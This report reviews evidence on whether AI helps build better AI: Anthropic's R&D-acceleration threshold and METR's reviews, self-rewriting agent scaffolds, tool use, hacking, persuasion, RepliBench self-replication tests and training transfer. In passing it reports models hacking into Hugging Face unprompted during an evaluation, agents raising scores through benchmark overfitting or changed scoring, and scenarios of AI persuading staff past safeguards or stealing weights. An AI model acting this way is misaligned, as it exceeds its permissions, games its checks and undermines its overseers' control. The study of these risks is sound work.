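Anthropic has used all these kinds of evidence except, judging by its published reasoning, a complete trial of an agent developing a leading model. In February 2026, it concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind this conclusion, including Anthropic's research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

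In its review that May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with Anthropic's argument. METR found that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Anthropic had also focused on full automation, and so missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do the whole job. METR based its own conclusion on other evidence, including its tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

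The tests were also becoming less useful. On the online forum LessWrong, wunan quoted a reading of one Anthropic model's documentation according to which scores on all of the company's AI research tests were near the maximum, so the tests could barely distinguish a good model from a better one. The heaviest users of that model reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, so a few people must have given very high figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

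A saturated test can't show that a model is below a threshold, so the observed pace of progress becomes more important as evidence. Anthropic's threshold, in force since July 2026, is based on that pace. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input.

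In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

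The data and the method are both so uncertain that an evaluator probably could not use a difference between 1.97 and 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR, thought it already had.

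### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

Cotra was relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team studied scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models itself. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

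Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with gradable answers. The team would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR added other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

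How large the increase looks also depends on the starting point. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was. This complicates applying Anthropic's threshold, which compares the present pace with the fastest sustained pace of the past rather than with an average that may include a slow period.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup by October 2026. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than about twice as fast.

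Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. Outsiders can't reproduce the 80% figure, on which the claim about AI's role depends, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

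If overall progress doubled, researchers would have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates a factor of about 10, though she is very uncertain. She reasons that models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each contributes half of the usual progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of 2 to 3. Better methods in turn need both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the computing power for experiments does not change, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in methods, which gives 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

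In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff had said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR considered the results very loose evidence. The average is close to Cotra's figure of 10 but gives it only weak support, because her figure depends on the assumption that nothing else sped up, and self-reported speedups could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

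Tadepalli disputes that assumption. A company whose researchers suddenly have several times as many ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. With his exponents, tripling the rate of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only 3 times as much if it triples too. He estimates that allowing for such an increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training does not settle this, because the computing power that goes into a finished model is different from the computing power used to try out ideas.

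Whether to count the extra computers as part of AI's effect depends on the question being asked. Someone forecasting progress at a rich company might include them, because AI made them more useful and so led the company to buy them. The fixed-budget definition of bootstrapping excludes them, because a larger budget would have helped even without better AI. According to Tadepalli, if experiments are this important, governments could slow AI research by restricting the computing power for them, even when AI labour is abundant.

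METR's evidence is also about people and AI working together. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. In that case, the whole company gained capabilities, drawing on its staff, data and computers as well as the model. Someone who only rents the same model lacks those resources and could not use it to build a leading successor. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore better evidence about what AI developers could produce than about what a criminal could do with a subscription.

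### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a different measure of progress. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) so that developers could use the measure in shared safety standards.

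*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the right answer rose from about 37% at 0.99 to about 47% at 0.76. That gain seems modest, so it is hard to judge from loss alone what a model can do.

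*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

AI might have caused this by helping OpenAI's researchers find better methods, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that was already available. This fits an OpenAI co-founder's earlier description of the first model of this period as two years of research coming to fruition together. The user does not claim that this explanation is certainly right,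 only that any alternative has to be more convincing than this one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress was rapid in those years, and most of it must have come from post-training. The steep line after February 2026 follows an unusually flat one, so a return to normal growth would also look like a dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz also mentions possible measurement problems, such as the small test set and a change in how the models split text into tokens, but doubts that they explain the shape of the curve.

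Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, it can also miss a great deal of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve in December, lists this as a disadvantage of using loss to set limits. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measured the effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equal loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall.

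The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that the sharp change in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two indexes of overall capability (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. Whatever the reason, the sevenfold figure does not mean that OpenAI's models were gaining abilities seven times as fast.

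### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build still better ones, while people contribute less and less. Kaplan writes that the industry must avoid it unless humans oversee it. Most sceptics accept that AI now helps with AI research, but doubt that it helps as much as METR thinks or that the gains will compound.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the writer nostalgebraist uses the timing of recent speedups to question whether AI assistance caused the one in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models had a speedup of about the same size, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling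 to the one from reasoning, Anthropic's leading models should have been improving about four times as fast as the old trend. Instead, each company had one doubling. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

This is a good objection to the public data, and METR's reply would have to come largely from evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR found that newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump, but this doesn't help to choose between the two explanations, since OpenAI's speedup from reasoning also lasted. METR itself gave other factors a large role in late 2025 and claims that AI had become the main cause a year later. A reader can't tell from the benchmark scores alone whether one cause replaced another.

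Another doubt is whether METR's estimate extends to research judgement, since it is for well-specified tasks and choosing what to work on is not one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. Forecasters often use a model's task horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. Naam found that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google observed, and that the gap was growing.

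Naam's figures are a strong argument against treating a benchmark horizon as a description of real research, but a weaker one against AI speeding up research, because a model that can only do short tasks may still help a team that gives it hundreds of them. Faster testing can also make up for some poor judgement, since a researcher who can try ten ideas has less need to pick the best one in advance. But running ten experiments takes ten times the computing power of running one, which brings back the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model.

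METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. He points out that outsiders had tended to underestimate the acceleration. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimates had risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7. METR then estimated 1.9, though part of that last increase came from adding internal models to the data. Past forecasts have been too low, which is a reason to take the higher ones seriously but doesn't show how long the trend will continue.

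The deepest disagreement is about whether AI's boost to research compounds. A company that gets one lasting boost from AI will improve its models faster than before, but at a steady rate. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation of models raises that rate again. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the break in Anthropic's trend, and no sign that the company's rate of improvement is rising. Cotra replies that a straight line already requires growing help from AI. Ideas become harder to find, and Anthropic's human staff is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more every month to keep progress at double speed. She argues that if AI's help then grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

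Both descriptions could be true. In the simple model, progress would follow a straight line if *r* were close to 1, with better AI just making up for harder problems. A small change in *r*, or in the supply of computers, would then speed progress up or slow it down. One year of noisy scores is too little to detect such a change. Launch dates don't help much, because a model can help develop its successor for months before its own public release. METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access to each model. A test of compounding would need those dates for several more generations, along with the number of staff and the computing power for experiments in each.

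## Coding, tool use, hacking and persuasion

Researchers can test on a small scale, in a week or two, whether gains in AI capability compound, though it may take several more generations of models to tell whether they compound at a whole AI company. An agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that programs well can rewrite its own scaffold. Researchers can then check whether the new version performs better, including at the next rewrite. Tool use, hacking and persuasion are harder to test in this way.

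### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, their program picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. The chosen agent read the logs of its test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive. The language model inside the agent never changed. A full run took about two weeks.

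The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% in a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The first agent could view or replace only whole files. Its descendants built tools that could show a few lines or replace a single phrase, and they began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of the gain carried over from one benchmark to the other. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original 20%.

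One control comes close to the causal definition of bootstrapping. The original agent wrote every modification, rather than its improved descendants, and progress slowed early. Better coding therefore seems to have helped the full system find further improvements.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used the same idea on an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a small model to a target score. Their system, AIDE², proposed 99 rewrites of the agent in eight days and kept seven, raising the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent that their company, Weco AI, had spent two years developing by hand scored 0.749. Every version had the same budget for each task, so the gain did not come from spending more. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection,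 including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

Part of the improvement came from shorter prompts. The original agent put the full history of its attempts into each prompt. The final one used short summaries, which made its prompts up to about 50 times smaller and left money for more attempts. The final agent also pursued several approaches at once, while the original always built on its best result so far.

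People still chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and decided when to accept a rewrite. In the main run, Weco's hand-built production agent proposed the rewrites, and it ran on a stronger language model than the agents it was rewriting. AIDE² was therefore closer to a more capable agent improving a simpler, related one than to an agent improving itself.

The final agent also contained a sensible patch for one task's scoring script, which had been failing every test case whenever a single one failed. But an agent that can change how its work is scored could also raise its score without doing better work. Srikanth and colleagues checked for a related kind of cheating on a separate set of programming tasks, looking for solutions that did well on the speed test but would be of little use in a real program. The rate of such solutions fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final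 one.

### Where the higher scores come from

A rewritten scaffold can score higher because it is better, because it spends more computing power on each task, or because it exploits quirks of the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separated these by writing the gain as

Δ*S* = *O* + *T* + *G*

Here *O* is overfitting, the part of the gain that disappears when researchers disable tricks specific to the benchmark. *T* is the part that the old scaffold would also have gained from the extra computing power. *G* is the rest, an upper bound on real improvement because the researchers may have missed some tricks. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, on average overfitting made up 54% of the gain and computing power 14%, so at most about a third was real improvement.

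In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a scaffold for a very small model that had to do household chores in a text-based simulation. The scaffold grew from 66 lines to 503 and completed every task it had been developed on, but it never called the model. It used only fixed rules and a list of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object. The causal definition counts the scaffold as part of the system, so the system did gain an ability, but the ability was extremely narrow and Opus had supplied the programming skill. When Opus rewrote its own scaffold for a set of mathematics questions, its score rose by 48.6 percentage points, but Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain to overfitting.

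Results were better on SWE-bench, where one small model gained 27 points and kept a little over half of that gain after the deductions. Two other models' SWE-bench gains showed no sign of overfitting or extra compute, but on tasks they had not seen, both models did worse with the new scaffold than with the old one. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) likewise found that rewritten scaffolds solve new tasks but fail some that the earlier version could solve.

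A simpler way to raise an agent's score is to let it try each task several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each method a budget of five attempts or rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands. Across three models, the original scaffold averaged 68.2% on a single attempt, and rewritten scaffolds averaged 67.4%. Making five attempts with the original scaffold and having the model select one gave 72.3%. When the methods could use the benchmark's own tests as feedback, repeated attempts had a larger lead, scoring 82.0% against 69.7% for rewritten scaffolds, but few users have tests that can identify the correct attempt.

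This does not refute the longer experiments, because Wang and colleagues tested one rewriting method for five rounds, while the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80. They also found that rewriting helped on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that gave detailed feedback and whose rules agents had to work out. Agents that adapted their scaffold to each game scored 80% higher than agents that spent the same budget refining their play with a fixed scaffold. Coding skill may be most useful for gaining new abilities when a task is new to the agent and gives it feedback on its progress.

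### Whether a better agent makes better improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, but they did not test this separately. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers found that agents' benchmark scores did not match their potential for self-improvement. They judge an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Beneath the Surface* also found that the strongest agent need not have the most room to improve.

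The direct test of whether a later improver is better than an early one is to give both the same agent to improve, with the same budget. If each works on a different agent, the later one may look better only because it started with a better agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, looked for this test in 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four had run the test. Three of the four found that the later improver was better, and the fourth had mixed results. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluated two or more complete runs of the self-improvement process.

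One of the three positive results comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), whose system can change its training data and weights as well as its scaffold. The updated improver raised the score by 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. This result covers only one update, and compounding would require the advantage to keep growing over many updates.

In a similar test in AIDE², an agent from the middle of the main run took over proposing rewrites, and Srikanth and colleagues compared it with the production agent in that role. After 50 steps, the average grades were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The new agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. The researchers called the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have cost too much.

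The largest reported difference comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let a system rewrite both the part that does tasks and the part that makes improvements (the improver) while it worked on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They then moved it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the evolved improver raised the score by 0.630 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original improver typically produced no gain. When the researchers moved only the improver, the gain was still 0.620. Among other things, the improver had built a memory and a record of which changes had worked.

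Those figures probably overstate the improver's ability. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. When the system could keep changing its improver for 200 rounds, the version with earlier experience reached 0.640 and one starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience may have saved time without raising the level the system could eventually reach.

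All these loops need some way to tell whether a change has helped. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 of them relied on running a test or simulation, or on trying to reproduce a known result. The other two were in robotic manipulation and one narrow legal task. An agent that programs well could write a dozen scaffolds for giving legal advice, but it would still need a way to tell which one gave the best advice.

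### Tools that fill a gap

An agent that can code can build its own tools, but often it can use one that already exists. If a user asks about a software library released after the model's training ended, a model without search can only guess. A model with search has to notice that it doesn't know the answer, write a suitable query, choose a reliable page and apply what it reads. A model may also know how to calculate a result but make a mistake in the arithmetic, which it can avoid by using a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs and returns their output.

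A specialised scientific model can give a language model an ability that search and arithmetic would not. For example, a language model may be unable to predict how a chain of amino acids folds, but it can pass the sequence to a program trained to do so and explain the predicted shape. Its answer then depends on the program being right. If the protein is very different from those in the program's training data, the language model needs another way to check the prediction, such as a laboratory experiment.

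Tan and colleagues say that leading models score about 55% without tools and about 65% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in many fields. If the two figures describe comparable models, tools let them answer about 22% of the questions they would otherwise have missed. This is not a controlled experiment, and a model with web access may sometimes find the answer online rather than information that helps it work the answer out.

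The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a better-controlled comparison, because the researchers tested different language models in both the original scaffold and the best evolved one. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23% to 33%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19% to 59.5%. The evolved scaffold had a better workflow as well as better tools, so the tools alone do not account for these gains. But with the same software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about four times as many percentage points as o3-mini. A test with poor tools could therefore rank the two models in the wrong order, as the original scaffold would have done here.

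The causal definition separates access to a tool from skill in using it. These comparisons changed the model's access or the whole scaffold, but not the model's skill. They are good evidence that tools give a system abilities it lacked, but weaker evidence that a model that got better at using tools would gain more abilities. People also usually install the tools, pay for them and grant permission to use them, so the system loses those abilities if people withdraw permission.

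### Hacking as a harm and as a means

Evaluators sometimes test hacking because an agent that can hack may be able to act without permission, but more often because of the damage hacking can do directly. Karnofsky proposes a threshold at which AI would raise the technical skill of a moderately resourced state's hackers to that of the top intelligence services, which could allow coordinated attacks on power and water plants. He proposes another for AI that finds valuable software flaws dramatically faster than people do. He cites an estimate that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused $10 billion in damage, and an attack like that is harmful even if the attackers gain nothing from it.

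Hacking is a bootstrapping capability because a successful intruder may obtain money, computers, passwords or private information. Karnofsky also suggests that stealing the weights of one generation of AI models could make it easier to steal the next. The thief would have a model that was good at hacking and that the developer could not switch off. He does not estimate how likely this is.

The models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026 completed the first part of such a chain without anyone asking them to. The incident is strong evidence that they can hack, but only weak evidence of bootstrapping, because what they took probably helped them only on that test. To gain a lasting ability, an agent would have to obtain something useful, keep it after the owner noticed, and know how to use it.

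In cyberattacks reported so far, people can do those later parts. Bengio and colleagues, citing AI companies' security analyses, write that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools to help with their operations. An attacker who already knows what to do with stolen data or computers does not need the AI to plan that.

Evaluators have measured hacking itself more closely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, with length measured by how long the tasks take human experts. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in two years. The estimate predates the models of 2026.

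Karnofsky's proposed tests also concentrate on the attack. In one, cyber experts use AI to attack consenting organisations, then tell the organisations how they got in. To test for bootstrapping as well, evaluators could give the agent a task it could not do unaided, then place something that would help, such as access to a specialised model, inside a practice network. The agent would pass only if it broke in and then completed the original task.

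### From changing opinions to recruiting helpers

An agent could use persuasion to recruit people, as it could use hacking to gain access to computers. People can sign contracts, carry parcels or vouch for someone, which software can't easily do alone. However, the best measurements of persuasion are of changes in political opinions, not of whether people will do tasks for an agent.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK. They measured how far a conversation moved people's agreement with a political statement, compared with a control group. The most persuasive setup moved it by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%.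 Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Models persuaded people mainly by packing the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues and also from 2025, reports experiments run before real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate they have heard about for years than about one of 707 policies.

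These are large effects for a single conversation, but the participants had volunteered to talk and only had to report an opinion afterwards. Someone persuaded to help has to act, do so well enough to be useful, and often keep helping after the conversation ends. If the request is strange or illegal, they also take a risk. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 on a scale of support for a policy has done none of this. In Hackenburg's experiments, well over a third of the effect of one model's conversations remained after a month. That is impressive for a change of opinion, but a helper whose commitment faded that much would be unreliable.

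The average effect may also be the wrong thing to measure. Unlike a campaign, which needs to influence many people slightly, an agent looking for a helper may need to influence only one person strongly. In a hypothetical case where one person in 10,000 would agree to a request, an agent that asked 20,000 people would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one who agreed, even though its average effect would be close to zero. However, any of the people it asked could report it.

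Karnofsky treats cheap political persuasion partly as a warning sign of extreme persuasive powers, which he worries an AI could use to talk an AI company's employees into bypassing the company's safeguards. He says it is not clear that such powers will emerge. For many ordinary purposes, an agent would not need them because it could pay someone instead, so the ability to earn money matters more than the ability to persuade.

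### Tests of resource acquisition

*RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without permission: obtaining money and computers, getting hold of its own weights, setting up copies, and keeping those copies going. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

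The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. According to its trends report, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% by the end of 2025, so the early weaknesses are a poor guide to what current models can do.

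Even a complete success would not test the last link, from resources to new abilities. A copy of a model has the same abilities as the original, so replication alone adds labour but no new skills. If an agent can't read Finnish, ten copies of it can't either, though together they might earn enough to hire a translator sooner than one could.

The table ranks the four candidate skills, with AI research for comparison, by the strength of the evidence that improving a skill leads a system to gain new abilities.

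| Rank | Candidate | What it can yield | Main route | Human help so far | Where the chain breaks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | Better scaffolds and tools | Making | People choose tasks and scoring rules | No reliable way to check a change; gains specific to a benchmark | Controlled experiments with some gains on new tasks; few tests of whether improvers improve |
| 2 | Tool use | Knowledge, exact calculation, specialist predictions | Acquiring | People build and install most tools | Lost access; wrong results that the agent can't detect | Large immediate gains; little that isolates skill from access |
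| 3 | AI research | Better models | Making | Whole research teams | Limited computing power for experiments; research judgement | Faster progress at Anthropic, with a disputed cause and much evidence redacted |
| 4 | Hacking | Money, computers, information, model weights | Acquiring | People direct many real operations | Detection; no use for what the agent obtains | Strong evidence of the skill; one real incident with a narrow gain |
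| 5 | Persuasion | Helpers, money, access | Acquiring | Researchers recruit the listeners | Agreement that does not lead to action | Large experiments on opinions, which did not measure recruitment |

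## How far training on mathematics and code carries over

A system can also gain an ability through training on a different skill. Developers train systems heavily on mathematics and code, so it matters whether the gains spread to law, biology and other subjects.

### Reading a transfer table

To find out, researchers take several copies of one model, train each copy on a different domain, and test every copy on every domain. With three domains and invented scores, in per cent, the result might look like this:

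| | Mathematics test | Code test | Law test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After mathematics training | 60 | 38 | 49 |
| After code training | 48 | 50 | 51 |
| After law training | 46 | 31 | 62 |

Each copy got better at what it practised, as the diagonal cells (60, 50 and 62) show, and the other cells show transfer. Mathematics training added 8 points to the code score, 40% of the 20 points that code training added. Training on either mathematics or code moved the law score by one point. If the law test has 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so those changes could easily be chance.

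The mathematics score rose after every kind of training, including training on law. Legal questions probably don't teach algebra, so the gain more likely comes from something all three kinds of training share, such as learning to finish an answer and put it where the scoring program reads it. Researchers could check this by training a fourth copy of the model only to format its answers correctly, then subtracting that copy's gains from those of the other three.

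Most of the experiments below use reinforcement learning on questions with a single checkable answer. The model writes several answers to each question, and if all of them are wrong, it learns nothing from that question.

### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, filled in such a table for Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters. They trained each copy on 5,000 problems. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. The logic problems ask which characters are lying, and the puzzles are of 36 different types. The gains, in percentage points, were:

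| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever kind of problem it was trained on, and training on logic problems helped almost as much as training on mathematics. Logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training on logic and puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and much less logic and puzzle material, so almost any further training could bring out its mathematical ability.

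*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, June 2025) had already reported this pattern in Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The study used 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models readily improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but to improve at logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables, they needed training in those domains.

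The gain in a domain also depended on the test. Training on other domains helped much more with short programming exercises than with the contest problems in LiveCodeBench, and more with MATH500 than with AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model mainly on hard mathematics instead of a mixture, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

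A table of separate training runs also doesn't show the effect of training on one subject after another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, and it scored 83% on mathematics and 41% on science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 78% on mathematics and 25% on science. A model trained only on science scored 38% on science, so the later mathematics training undid much of the earlier progress.

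### How much of the gain is layout

The 9-point gain on GPQA is poor evidence that mathematics training taught the model any science. Before this training, the model scored about 10%, although guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. After the training it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing.

The MATH500 gains have a similar problem. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model and got 71.6% before any training, compared with about 40% in the other experiment. The 71.6% is also higher than the 66.3% that Yang and colleagues recorded at the end of mathematics training, though they also report 82.8% for a mathematics-trained model in a separate comparison. Differences in prompting, sampling and scoring apparently can change the score as much as the training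 does.

Yin and colleagues still found transfer, but less of it. After reinforcement learning, their models scored between 77.6% and 81.0% on MATH500, a gain of 6 to 9 points. A model trained only on open-ended chat requests, with rewards from a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer, reached 79.2%, against 79.8% for a model trained on mathematics. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to between 19.6% and 21.6%, and only 1.8% of answers before training had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Together, these figures are fairly strong evidence that the models became better at mathematics. Mathematics training also raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, but the error analysis did not cover code, so some of that gain could come from better formatting.

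Layout may also explain some of the apparent harm. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: a base model and an instruction-tuned model, already trained on examples to follow requests. Training on mathematics made both better at puzzles but usually worse at code. The base model's average code score fell from 67.5% to 60.6% after training on competition mathematics, and to 29.6% after training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

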